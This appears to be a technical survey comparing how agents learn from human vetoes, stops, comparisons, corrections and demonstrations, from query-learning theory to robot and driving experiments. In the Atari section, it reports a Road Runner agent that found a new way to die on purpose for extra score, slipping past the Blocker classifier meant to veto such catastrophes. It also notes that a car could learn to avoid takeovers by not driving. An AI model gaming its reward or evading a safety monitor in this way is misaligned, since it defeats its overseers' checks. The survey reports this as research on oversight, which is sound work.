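1. The learner starts with an empty list, which accepts no trips, and asks whether it is correct.
2. The teacher replies with a trip that Ana would accept but the list leaves out.
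3. The learner removes that trip's features one at a time, asking each time whether she would still accept it. If she would, it leaves the feature out, and otherwise it puts the feature back.
4. The features that remain form one of her alternatives. The learner adds it to the list and asks again whether the list is correct.

With m alternatives and n possible features, this takes at most m + 1 equivalence queries and mn membership queries. Without counterexamples, the number of queries can grow exponentially. Angluin constructs rules with 40 features and 21 alternatives that need 1,048,575 queries in the worst case if the teacher answers only yes or no. If the teacher also gives counterexamples, 22 equivalence queries and 840 membership queries are enough.

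Most of those 862 answers are still a plain yes or no. The few counterexamples matter because each gives the learner an acceptable trip to take apart, which it might never have found by guessing. So an overseer can make her vetoes far more useful by occasionally giving an example.

A counterexample helps only if the teacher chooses it well. In a construction that Angluin calls the double sunflower, a learner facing N hypotheses may need N − 1 queries, even if it can use six kinds of query and receive counterexamples for all of them except membership queries. The proof assumes that the teacher always picks the least helpful counterexample. A cooperative teacher could respond to the first wrong guess with an item that belongs only to the correct set, and the learner would then be able to identify that set immediately.

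As with the paint chart, yes-or-no answers can be enough if the learner can ask about more than one case at a time. Veto-only oversight doesn't allow such questions. Suppose Ana judges flights by 20 yes-or-no features and refuses any flight with a forbidden pair of properties. Angluin reports an algorithm by Raymond Board that asks questions such as "Would you ever accept a flight that has a connection and isn't refundable?" It identifies every forbidden pair with at most 41² = 1,681 of these questions.

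### Adding comparisons

Comparisons can also spare the overseer many vetoes. Suppose Ana scores flights by a weighted sum of departure time and price and accepts any flight above a certain score. She accepts a 10:00 flight for €150, and she prefers an 11:00 flight for €160. A 12:00 flight for €170 is again an hour later and €10 more, so its score must be higher still, and the assistant can infer that she would accept it. If the assistant knew only that she accepted the first two flights, it couldn't infer this, because the second might have barely passed.

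*Active classification with comparison queries* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2017) uses this kind of inference in an algorithm for options with two features. In each round, the algorithm picks 30 options at random and asks which ones the person likes. It then uses up to 30 comparisons to find the option closest to the dividing line on each side. From these it infers the answers for two wedge-shaped regions, which have at least a 50% chance of containing at least half of the remaining options.

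At that rate, the learner would need about 40 rounds, or 2,400 answers, for a million flights. With yes-or-no labels alone, it may have to ask about nearly every flight.

How much comparisons help depends heavily on the number of features. With one feature, the learner doesn't need them, because binary search can label a million options using about 22 yes-or-no answers. With three or more features, Kane and colleagues construct sets of n options that require a number of answers proportional to n, even with comparisons. Every hypothesis in their construction ranks the options in the same order, so the learner can't use comparisons to tell the hypotheses apart.

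Those sets are unusual, and comparisons help again under fairly natural conditions. If each option is a combination of N yes-or-no features, there are 2^N options, but the number of answers needed with comparisons grows only as N², ignoring logarithmic factors. For 20 features, N² is 400, while learning from labels alone may require labeling all 1,048,576 options. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) proves a similar advantage in any number of dimensions when the options come from a distribution that meets weak conditions.

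### Naming the feature that matters

Suppose the assistant books a 6:10 flight because Ana accepted a similar one last August. She could reply, "No, this one is on a school day." The assistant may have thousands of facts about each flight, and her reply identifies the one that matters.

Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) analyse exchanges of this kind in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*. In their example, the learner classifies a seahorse as a mammal and points to a horse as a similar case. The teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and names a feature that separates the two animals, "lives in water". This feature separates the group that contains seahorses from the group that contains horses, but not all fish from all mammals, since whales also live in water.

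They assume that the cases fall into m groups, that every case in a group has the same correct answer, and that a single feature separates any two groups with different answers. Their algorithm then makes at most m² mistakes, because it keeps at most one rule per group, each mistake adds one condition to a rule, and no rule needs more than m conditions. The bound doesn't depend on the number of available features, so with ten groups the algorithm makes at most 100 mistakes whether there are fifty features or a million. In a small test on 101 animals with 21 features, the algorithm made 14 mistakes before it classified them all correctly.

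*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) shows an even larger gap. In a problem it constructs, a learner that receives such explanations makes at most one mistake, while a learner that receives only the correct answers has no finite bound on its mistakes.

Explanations can also contain errors. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Dasgupta and Sabato, 2020) proves bounds for imperfect teachers in the model with groups, and these bounds still don't depend on the number of features. For explanations in general, Bar Oz and colleagues prove that once the teacher makes mistakes, no algorithm can guarantee that the learner's average excess error shrinks toward zero, even in some problems where a perfect teacher could have taught it quickly. The learner can fall back on correct answers only if they would have been enough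 to teach it without explanations.

These proofs count the learner's mistakes but not the teacher's work. A NeurIPS reviewer of *Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (2018) objected that the method seemed to shift all the effort of building the model to the user. Ana knows why she refused the flight, so she can name the reason in a few seconds, but a teacher who judges by feel may find this much harder.

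### Slight improvements

A correction can be useful even if it is far from ideal. *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning* (Shivaswamy and Joachims, 2012) studies systems whose users return something slightly better than the system's proposal. For instance, someone who skips the first search result and clicks the second and fourth has in effect proposed a ranking with those two at the top.

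Their algorithm keeps a weight for each feature and proposes the option with the highest weighted sum. After each correction, it sets

new weights = old weights + features of the corrected version − features of the proposal

When Ana replaces the 6:10 flight with the 10:40, the agent raises its weight on late departures and lowers its weight on low fares. She doesn't have to say how much either flight is worth to her.

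Suppose each correction closes at least a share α of the gap in value between the proposal and the best option. After T rounds, the average gap is then at most

2RW / (α√T)

where R limits the size of the feature values and W is the size of the true weights. If R and W are both 1, the average gap falls to 0.1 within 400 rounds when every correction is perfect, and within 1,600 when each closes only half of the gap. At α = 0.1, the bound rises to 40,000 rounds, so very timid corrections can still teach slowly.

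The bound gives no guarantee for vetoes, even if we treat a veto as a correction that replaces the proposal with no booking. Ana doesn't veto an acceptable flight when she would much prefer another. When she stays silent, none of the gap between the two flights is closed, so α is zero.

When there are only two options and Ana always wants one of them, a veto gives the same information as a correction, because refusing one option identifies the other as the one she wants. Shivaswamy and Joachims use two-option choices like this to prove that no algorithm can improve on the 1/√T rate in general, even with perfect corrections.

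People sometimes give slight improvements without trying. Shivaswamy and Joachims used data from 16 students who answered ten questions with Google. They built a new ranking from each student's clicks and checked it against human assessors' judgements. The new ranking was better than the original for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. Later work extends the theory to teachers with limited skill. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) bounds the average effort of an expert who can make only small, local improvements, and *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (2021) derives the same worst-case rate within a framework for robots.

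### Three ways to read an edit

Writing and coding assistants receive corrections whenever users edit their drafts. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* that a designer can treat the edited text as a demonstration to imitate, as preferred to the original, or as the source of a score based on how much the user changed.

Their theory uses γ, the smallest probability, across all drafts, that a user will edit a draft into the ideal response. They also assume that users change worse text into better text more often than the reverse, in a ratio that depends on the difference in quality. Under these assumptions, editing reduces the distance between the agent's drafts and the ideal by at least a fraction γ. If γ is 0.3 and the distance is 0.5, the edited drafts are at most 0.35 from the ideal.

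If edited drafts still fall short of the best response, an agent that imitates them can fall short too, and more edits of the same kind won't necessarily fix this. Comparisons avoid this problem because even a small edit shows which version is better. However, they may require a lot of data if the original drafts cover only a small part of what the agent could write. Scores are most efficient when the amount of editing follows a simple formula and the original drafts include good responses often enough.

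Misra and colleagues tested the first two readings, and combinations of them, with a language model playing the user. A thorough editor fixed everything it disliked in a draft, while a partial editor fixed only a random selection. The table shows how much the thorough editor then changed in new drafts, relative to their length, so lower is better.

| Training | Summaries, thorough editor | Summaries, partial editor | Emails, thorough editor | Emails, partial editor |
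|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitating the edits | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Comparing edit and draft | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one objective | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

On summaries, imitation worked much better with thorough edits than with partial ones, as the theory predicts. No method was best in every column of the results, and training on comparisons alone made the agent worse in one column. Choosing among the trained models during use had the smallest worst-case gap to the best method.

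If the users could only refuse drafts, the agent would have no better text to imitate or compare with its own. It would also get the same penalty for a draft with one wrong word as for a useless one, instead of a penalty that reflects the amount of editing.

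## Simulated teachers: feedback types compared on the same task

Many of the proofs in the last section concern worst cases. To study ordinary cases, researchers can give the same learner the same task several times and change only the type of feedback. Few people would be willing to give that much feedback, so the teacher is usually a program. It has access to the true reward function and can generate as many stops, comparisons, corrections or demonstrations as the researchers want.

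### Everything each kind of feedback could reveal

*Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards* (Larian, Belsare and colleagues, 2025) begins with a robot that moves around a grid of two rows and three columns until it reaches the bottom-right square. Each square has one of two colours, and the reward function has one weight per colour. Doubling both weights doesn't change the best route, so the researchers scale every pair of weights to length 1. All possible reward functions then lie on a circle, and each inequality the robot learns rules out half of the circle.

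The simulated teacher produced comparisons, corrections and emergency stops from 3,000,000 random runs of up to ten steps. It also demonstrated the best route from each of the five non-final squares. The part of the circle that was left always contained the true reward function. That part was smallest with comparisons, followed by corrections, then demonstrations, and was largest with emergency stops.

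A short calculation shows why stops leave so much open. If w stands for the weights, a stop means that

w · (features of the steps so far) ≥ w · (features of the whole run)

The steps so far appear on both sides and cancel, leaving only the condition that the steps still to come are worth zero or less. Larian and colleagues prove a similar lemma, that a stop constrains the weights only in directions spanned by the features of the halted run, while a comparison with a different enough run adds a new direction. For example, if Ana's assistant only books flights, she could stop a thousand bookings without revealing what she thinks of trains, but comparing one flight with one train would reveal it.

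Stops can be uninformative even about features that the run contains. Suppose the overseer assigns a penalty of 2.3 to each step on red and 1 to each step on blue. She would stop every run immediately, and the robot would learn only that both colours are bad. With comparisons, the robot could first ask whether she prefers three red steps or seven blue ones. She would pick red, for a total penalty of 6.9 instead of 7. It could then offer four red steps or nine blue ones, and she would pick blue, for a penalty of 9 instead of 9.2. From these two answers, the robot would know that red is between 2.25 and 2.33 times as bad as blue.

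Stops are much more informative when the rest of a run mixes good and bad steps. Suppose a blue step is worth 1 instead of −1. She then stops a run with four red and nine blue steps to come, because they add up to −0.2, but lets one with three red and seven blue steps continue, because they add up to 0.1. The robot can work out the same range, 2.25 to 2.33, only if it also learns from her silence. The regions that Larian and colleagues compare use only the stops, so they would miss the upper limit.

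### Why comparisons come out ahead

Like the choice formula, Larian and colleagues' analysis treats every kind of feedback as comparisons between runs. Stops, corrections and demonstrations compare only runs that start from the same place, while plain comparisons can pair any two runs. The complete set of plain comparisons therefore includes all the information the other kinds could provide, and it rules out at least as many reward functions as a complete set of stops or corrections.

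They also claim that it always leaves strictly fewer, but this is true only if the runs vary somewhat. If there is only one feature and it is bad, a single stop shows this and comparisons can add nothing. If all runs start from the same place, any comparison could also have been given as a correction. Ana's assistant always starts from an empty itinerary, so in principle she could teach it as much by correcting its drafts as by comparing pairs of them.

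The ranking also assumes that the teacher answers every possible question. An assistant needs 39 answers to find the best of forty flights by comparisons alone, if it assumes nothing about how their features relate. Ana can give it the same 39 inequalities by booking her favourite. But her booking doesn't rank the other 39 flights, as a complete set of comparisons would.

### What forty pieces of feedback achieve

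In a second test, Larian and colleagues limited the feedback to 15 demonstrations or 40 items of any other kind, and averaged the results over 20 random seeds. They measured regret, the reward the robot loses by following its own policy instead of the best one. They scaled regret so that 0 is as good as the best policy and 1 is no better than moving at random.

A robot that doesn't know the true reward function can still estimate a bound on its regret. It samples many reward functions from its current beliefs, calculates its regret under each, and takes the value that 95% of those regrets stay below. This bound was near zero after about four demonstrations. With comparisons, it fell but levelled off above zero. Corrections lowered it faster and further than comparisons did. With stops, it kept fluctuating.

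Counting each demonstration as one item makes demonstrations look more efficient than they are, because the learner treats every step as a separate choice among all the available moves. A route across a five-by-five grid can take eight moves, so four demonstrations may contain about 30 choices. That is still fewer than 40 comparisons, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 4 and 40.

Corrections and comparisons swapped ranks between the two tests. Larian and colleagues' explanation is that a few dozen comparisons are too few to rank all the runs, and that corrections suit tasks with a goal to reach. The way they simulate corrections probably also favors corrections. In the small grid, the teacher looks at alternatives from the same start and returns the best, so every correction includes a good run, whereas a random comparison may be between two bad ones. The robot taught by corrections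 acted on the teacher's values better, even though comparisons reduced uncertainty about the reward function more.

The researchers also tested whether a robot can tell when it has had enough feedback. They tried three rules: stop learning when the regret bound is low, when uncertainty about the reward function is low, or when the policy no longer changes. They scored each rule from 0 to 1, deducting points when the robot declared success too early or failed to detect it.

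| Feedback | Low regret bound | Low uncertainty | Unchanged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Comparisons | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Corrections | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Emergency stops | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

None of the three rules worked with stops. The best was to wait until the policy stopped changing, but the policy was often still poor at that point. An agent under veto-only oversight may have the same difficulty, since a long stretch without changes can mean either that it has learned the task or that it can learn nothing more from vetoes.

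### Demonstrations first, comparisons later

A robot can use more than one kind of feedback. Jeon and colleagues let a robot choose between asking for a demonstration and asking for a comparison as it learned how much a simulated person liked red, green and blue in grids of 25 by 25 coloured squares. In each of ten rounds, it picked the question that it expected to rule out the most reward functions. The researchers repeated this for 50 true reward functions and tested what the robot had learned on four new grids.

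The robot learned a great deal from demonstrations in the first rounds and then little more. It learned more slowly from comparisons, but they eventually narrowed the possibilities further. When it could use both, it started with demonstrations and switched to comparisons. It ended with less regret than with demonstrations alone, and got there in fewer rounds than with comparisons alone.

Entropy explains the switch from demonstrations to comparisons. At the start, the robot can't predict which route the person will take, so seeing it is informative. After a few demonstrations, nearly all the remaining reward functions have the same best route, so another demonstration would show the robot what it already expects. They may still rank two inferior routes differently, and the robot can ask about that in a comparison.

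*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) proves that if the teacher follows the choice formula, collecting demonstrations before choosing comparisons gives at least as much information as starting with the comparisons. This is because the robot can use the demonstrations to choose its comparisons, while the person would give the same demonstrations whatever the robot had asked before.

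In *INQUIRE* (Fitzgerald, Koppol and colleagues, 2022), a robot can ask for a demonstration, a correction, a comparison, or a yes or no on a single run. The yes or no is close to a veto, which Jeon and colleagues did not include. Before each question, the robot estimates the information gain of the best question of each type and asks the one with the highest value.

The tests used four simulated tasks with 20 questions each. In one, the robot directly estimated a list of eight numbers, which is a simplified version of learning reward weights. The other three tasks were steering a simple mechanical system, landing a spacecraft, and placing toppings on a pizza for someone who wanted them evenly spaced on the left half only.

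When all questions took equal effort to answer, the robot's choices depended on the task. In the first task, where a demonstration would have revealed the answer, it asked for corrections in its first 14 to 18 questions and then for comparisons. In the last three tasks, it asked for one demonstration and then almost only for comparisons. It asked no yes-or-no questions in any of these tasks.

The researchers compared this robot with others that could ask only one type of question, and with one that always began with three demonstrations and then asked for comparisons. They scored each robot by the area under its learning curve, which counts the error after every question and so rewards early learning. The robot that chose its question types freely had the best average score across the tasks. Its lead was clearest when every question had to start from the same situation. A second demonstration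 from the same starting point is likely to repeat the first, so the robot that could ask only for demonstrations kept getting information it already had.

### What happens when answers have a price

When Fitzgerald and colleagues gave each type of feedback a cost, the robot asked more yes-or-no questions. The costs were 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a yes or no. The increase came at the start when steering the mechanical system, in the middle when estimating the eight numbers, and throughout when landing the spacecraft. On average, the robot also learned more for the same total cost than the robots it was compared with.

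The rule it used divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, so a demonstration with four times the cost of a yes-or-no question doesn't need to provide four times the information to score as well.

| Question | Cost | Information needed to match a yes or no under this rule | If the rule divided by the cost itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 20 | 1.86 times as much | 4 times as much |
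| Correction | 15 | 1.68 times as much | 3 times as much |
| Comparison | 10 | 1.43 times as much | 2 times as much |
| Yes or no | 5 | – | – |

Dividing by the cost itself, rather than its logarithm, would have given the robot even more reason to ask yes-or-no questions. The logarithm also makes the robot's choices depend on the unit of cost. If we write the same four costs as 200, 150, 100 and 50, a demonstration has to provide only 1.35 times the information of a yes or no to be chosen. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) has a similar difficulty with one of the methods it tests, which weighs information against the cost of asking a person and needs a tuned scale factor to make the two comparable.

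The yes-or-no answer in *INQUIRE* also sets a higher standard than a veto. According to Callaghan (2023), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, the simulated teacher says yes only if a run is at least as good as three quarters of a random sample. A random run then gets a yes about a quarter of the time, and the answer has an entropy of 0.81 bits. Ana, by contrast, approves anything better than no booking. The frequent use of low-effort yes-or-no questions in this experiment is therefore better evidence about a demanding critic than about an overseer who refuses only what she can't accept.

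### When the teacher is unreliable

Demonstrations look strong in these studies partly because the simulated teachers demonstrate well. Ghosal and colleagues varied the teacher's reliability, β in the choice formula, using the same value for every kind of feedback. Demonstrations gave the most information when β was high, but comparisons gave more than demonstrations when it was low.

Their explanation is that a demonstrator chooses from a long list, most of which may tell the robot nothing. Suppose Ana's favourite hotel is one of four, all equally likely, and the booking site lists 36 others. Her favourite is worth 1 to her and every other hotel is worth 0. In a demonstration, she picks from all forty. In a comparison, she picks between two of the four candidates. For a veto, say that having no booking is worth 0.5 to her, and the assistant proposes one of the four. The information gain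 in bits is then:

| β | Demonstration | Comparison | Veto or approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 1.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

At β = 1, the simulated teacher picks her favourite from the full list only 7% of the time, and usually picks one of the 36 hotels that give the assistant no information. A comparison leaves those hotels out. At β = 5, she picks her favourite 79% of the time, and the assistant learns three times as much from a demonstration as from either alternative.

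The veto does as well as the comparison in the last row because the example is set up in its favour. Ana would rather have no booking than any hotel but her favourite, so a hotel she approves is almost certainly her favourite. When she compares two hotels and neither is her favourite, she has to guess. If she would accept most of the hotels on the list, the assistant would learn much less from her approvals.

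A robot that chooses its own questions therefore needs to know how reliable each kind of answer is. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a teacher with a β of 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stops and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed a β of 1 for all three chose its questions badly, because it overrated the demonstrations and underrated the comparisons. When it overestimated β for all three, it learned worse mainly because of how it interpreted the answers.

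One remedy is to test the teacher first. The researchers gave the simulated teacher four known reward functions, collected five items of feedback under each, and estimated β from the results. This also helped with some teachers that didn't follow the choice formula. One of them undervalued later rewards and gave too much weight to the most intense moment of a run. With β fixed at 1, the robot's regret from this teacher's demonstrations was 0.37, where 0 is ideal and 1 is no better than random. Estimating β reduced it to 0.11, and a robot given the exact biases reached 0.05. Estimating β didn't help with teachers that were too optimistic about the outcomes of the robot's moves, and it made little difference with short-sighted emergency stops.

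They also tested this with seven people, who each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The controls for demonstrating were deliberately slippery. Estimating β improved what the robot learned from demonstrations, and helped most when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request. It made little difference to comparisons, which people already answered almost perfectly. A study of seven people on one small task can't establish how reliable people generally are, but it shows that a bad interface can be enough to remove the advantage of demonstrations.

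### Ten thousand pieces of feedback

All these experiments use reward functions with only a few weights. Larger systems often train a neural network to predict the reward from feedback, and train the agent to maximise that prediction. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of simulated feedback this way in ten environments, including walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. The simulated teacher could rate short stretches of behaviour from 1 to 10, compare them, correct them or demonstrate better ones. It could also say how good a typical situation was, or which of two situations was better. Each agent learned from about 10,000 pieces of one kind of feedback.

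No kind of feedback was best in every environment. The two kinds of description generally did best, but demonstrations did better in a swimming task. Comparisons, the usual choice for training language models, had no clear advantage. In some environments the agents matched an expert trained on the true reward, but in others they fell well short of it with every kind of feedback.

The descriptions succeeded partly because Metz and colleagues sorted the agent's experiences into groups of similar situations and told the learner the average true reward of each group. A person giving the same feedback would have to assign an accurate reward to 10,000 combinations of joint angles and movements. The researchers acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

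Errors also affected the feedback types differently. As the researchers added noise, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward than those learned from descriptions did. A moderate amount of noise in corrections sometimes improved the final agent. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise kept the network from giving too much weight to tiny differences between stretches of behaviour.

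Their most surprising result was a weak link between how closely an agent's learned reward tracked the true one and how well the agent performed. In one task, a simulated humanoid came close to expert performance with a learned reward that barely tracked the true one. In another, a four-legged robot did poorly although its learned reward tracked the true one closely. So experiments that score feedback by how closely the robot's weights match the teacher's, as *INQUIRE* partly does, may not predict which robot will behave best.

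Averaging the predictions from all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind for one running robot, but did no better than the average kind for a two-legged walker. None of the six was a veto. The closest was a rating, which can carry up to 3.3 bits with ten possible scores, more than three times the maximum for a veto.

### Teachers built from the learner's own assumptions

In most of these experiments, the simulated teacher gives feedback according to the same model the learner uses to interpret it. When both use the choice formula for stops, the learner has to deal with chance errors but not misunderstanding. The results then show how much information each kind of feedback contains for a learner that interprets it correctly, but they can't show whether people press stop for the reasons the formula assumes.

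Even a small mismatch between teacher and robot can affect learning. Callaghan gave simulated robots and teachers different ways of representing a reward. Some representations included only the relative importance of features, while others also included target values, such as a preferred distance. The robots typically learned best when their representation matched the teacher's. The yes-or-no answers in *INQUIRE* also involve a mismatch, because the teacher applies a fixed cut-off while the robot assumes that the chance of a yes rises smoothly with how well the run compares with an exponentially weighted average of the alternatives.

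Mistakes may also do more harm in some kinds of feedback than in others, but *INQUIRE* can't show this because its teacher never errs. Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that a person's imperfect demonstration may still get the task done, whereas a person who mistakenly answers yes or no can tell the robot the opposite of what they meant.

The teacher's effort is just as uncertain, because Fitzgerald and colleagues chose their effort values as an example and Larian and colleagues leave the question to future work. We can combine the two studies to see how much these values matter. If a demonstration takes 20 units of effort and a stop takes 2, the four demonstrations that brought regret near zero in Larian and colleagues' test took as much effort as 40 stops, which did not settle the robot's policy. But a demonstration might take ten minutes and a stop one second, at least for someone who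 is watching anyway. Four demonstrations would then take as long as 2,400 stops, far more than were tried in that test. Results from the small grid suggest that even 2,400 stops would leave some of the reward function undecided, since three million random runs left more possibilities open with stops than with any other kind of feedback.

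## Robots, games and driving: experiments in learning from stops

In most of the simulations so far, a program pressed the stop button, often for exactly the reasons the learner assumed. Since 2017, researchers have also had people interrupt game-playing programs, cars and robots. The machines often learned what to avoid within hours or minutes. But nearly all of them got their goal from something other than the stops, such as a game score, a reward for moving forward, recorded demonstrations, or the overseer's own actions after taking over.

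### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) asked whether an agent could learn a video game without ever doing anything its overseer found unacceptable. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner, usually by touching a coyote. The agent's reward was the game score, so it needed vetoes only to learn what to avoid.

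For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game and vetoed catastrophic actions before they took effect. Each time, the agent received a penalty and a safe action replaced the one it had chosen. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate the vetoes. It oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at full speed.

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

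An earlier Blocker for Road Runner had failed. An agent can score more in the game by dying at the right moment, because it then replays part of the easy first level. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. This probably looked unlike anything in the Blocker's training data, and the death rate rose to one every 500 frames. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels among the 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the rate by a factor of 20.

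The overseer's rule was simple, that the agent must not die on level one, but the Blocker was given only examples of it. The agent had a reason to search for cases the examples didn't cover. Saunders and colleagues suggest adding explanations of what caused each catastrophe, which would take the overseer more time per veto but might make a reliable Blocker possible with fewer vetoes.

The agents didn't reliably learn the rule either. When the researchers kept the penalties but stopped blocking catastrophic actions after the human had left, the agents went on causing catastrophes at a low rate in all three games. In Pong, the cause was forgetting. An agent that had mastered the game rarely tried the forbidden move, so it was rarely penalized, and the probability it gave to that move drifted between one in a billion and 30%. When the researchers froze a trained agent and removed the randomness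 from its choices, it stopped trying the move altogether.

### What the overseer's time buys

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as a product of three numbers:

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, at 0.8 seconds per observation and 166 observations per catastrophe, collecting 120 catastrophes took about 4.4 hours. It was this quick because an untrained agent often attempts the forbidden move. After the agent had learned to avoid it, only about one observation in 100,000 was a catastrophe, and collecting 120 examples at that rate would take 110 days.

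The entropy formula predicts this slowdown. An observation can carry at most 0.053 bits when one in 166 draws a veto, and at most 0.00018 bits when one in 100,000 does. The problem is worse if the agent takes a long time to reach the dangerous places. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and many ledges to fall from, the researchers estimate at least a year of watching.

One proposal is to use an agent that seeks out catastrophes early, while a person is there to block them. An agent that learns faster could make things worse, because it would stop attempting catastrophes before the Blocker had enough examples to learn from.

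An overseer can also use stops to keep the agent out of states it doesn't need to visit, as in the 2019 emergency-stop study by Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa. They derived a limit on the reward lost this way. Suppose each run lasts 100 steps, each step gives a reward of at most 1, and a competent expert's chances of entering each of the blocked states add up to 1%. The best policy that stays out of those states then earns at most 1 less per run than the expert.

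### Driving until someone takes over

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues taught a small electric car to follow a 250-metre stretch of private road using one camera. The reward at each moment was the car's forward speed, and a run ended when the safety driver took over. The car therefore learned to maximise the distance it covered before a takeover.

| Driving policy | Training runs | Training time | Takeovers on the test road |
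|---|---|---|---|
| Random steering and speed | – | – | 34 |
| Straight ahead at constant speed | – | – | 11 |
| Trained on raw camera images | 35 | 37 minutes | 1 |
| Trained on compressed images | 11 | 15 minutes | 0 |

The best version had driven less than 200 metres in training, although the researchers had first tuned the learning settings in a simulator. They gave the car no map and never told it where the lane was, so it had to learn this from when the driver intervened. Rewarding speed kept the car from parking to avoid takeovers.

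Kendall and colleagues saw that this reward could still make a car avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic. They also expected the training signal to weaken as the car improved and takeovers became rare.

The driver could delete a run that had ended for a reason other than bad driving, for example because another car needed the road. The learning algorithm then ignored that takeover.

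*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used no reward for speed. A person with a remote control followed a small wheeled robot along pavements. When the robot hit something or entered the street or a driveway, or was about to, the person switched off its autonomy and steered it back. Engineers call this a disengagement. The recordings covered 17.4 kilometres in six hours and contained 1,926 disengagements, about one every nine metres.

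A neural network learned from recordings to predict the likelihood of a disengagement at each upcoming step, given the current camera image and a planned series of headings. The robot compared many paths and took the one with the lowest predicted risk. On 2.3 kilometres of new pavement, it travelled an average of 87.5 metres before a disengagement. A robot that imitated the uninterrupted parts of the same recordings averaged 13.4 metres.

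Kahn and colleagues also tried the method of Kendall and colleagues, which managed only 2 metres. They had to rebuild it without its source code and gave it no reward for speed, so the result is weak evidence about the original car. But it does show that two algorithms can get very different results from the same stops.

Of the robot experiments in this section, LaND comes closest to veto-only oversight. A person steered the robot back after each stop, but the robot didn't learn to copy this. The designers still supplied part of the goal by letting the robot choose only its heading, so it couldn't avoid disengagements by standing still. On a pavement without junctions, a robot that keeps moving and avoids disengagements is doing the task. At a junction, someone would have to tell it which way to go, and the method has a separate term for that instruction.

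After training on another 1.3 kilometres of data, the robot's average distance between disengagements on the same stretch rose from 101 to 218 metres. But at that rate, collecting another 1,926 disengagements would take 420 kilometres of pavement, or about 145 hours at the original pace.

### Discomfort that builds up

A passenger may end a ride because of everything that has happened since it began. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model this by giving each step a hidden cost, c, which adds to the passenger's discomfort. The probability of a stop at step h is

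P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₕ)))

where b measures the passenger's patience. Say b is 5, each hard braking costs 2, and everything else costs nothing. The chance of a stop is then 5% just after the first hard braking, 27% after the second and 73% after the third. An agent that blamed only the last step would conclude that the third braking was much worse than the other two, when all three were equally bad. Costs can also be negative, so a stretch of smooth driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

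The agent estimates the costs from every step, including those where nobody stops it. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that over K runs, its total loss compared with the best policy grows roughly as √K, so the average loss per run shrinks toward zero. The bound contains a factor √κ. If the probability of a stop can be as low or as high as p, then κ is at least 1 / (p(1 − p)). This makes √κ at least 2 at p = 50%, about 10 at p = 1% and about 100 at p = 0.01%, so the guarantee is weak for an overseer who hardly ever intervenes.

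The researchers tested a practical version in a driving game that rewarded the agent for overtaking. Five people watched recorded driving and stopped it a total of 512 times when they felt "continual discomfort". The researchers then trained a model to predict these stops and used it in place of a human passenger while the agent learned.

| How the agent handled stops | Average score |
|---|---|
| Made no allowance for them | 4.9 |
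| Took a fixed penalty for each one | 7.4 |
| Estimated the discomfort behind them | 8.3 |
| Estimated the discomfort and took a penalty for it at every step | 11.8 |

Scores varied by about 1.5 points between training runs, so the difference between 7.4 and 8.3 could be chance, but 11.8 is clearly better. But in a version where a simulated passenger disliked the agent collecting coins, the extra penalty lowered the score from 8.7 to 6.

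Here too, the task reward supplied the goal. A stop ended the run and prevented the agent from collecting more reward, so to keep overtaking, it had to learn what its passenger would tolerate.

### The moment of takeover as the reward

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) removed the task reward in *RLIF*. Their algorithm gives a reward of −1 to the step just before an intervention and 0 to every other step. After intervening, the person may control the robot for a few steps before handing it back. The algorithm stores both the robot's and the person's steps and learns to choose actions that lead to fewer interventions.

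RLIF is based on the idea that people find it easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, a car that imitates the driver learns to slam on the brakes, while one trained with RLIF learns to avoid the situation that made braking necessary.

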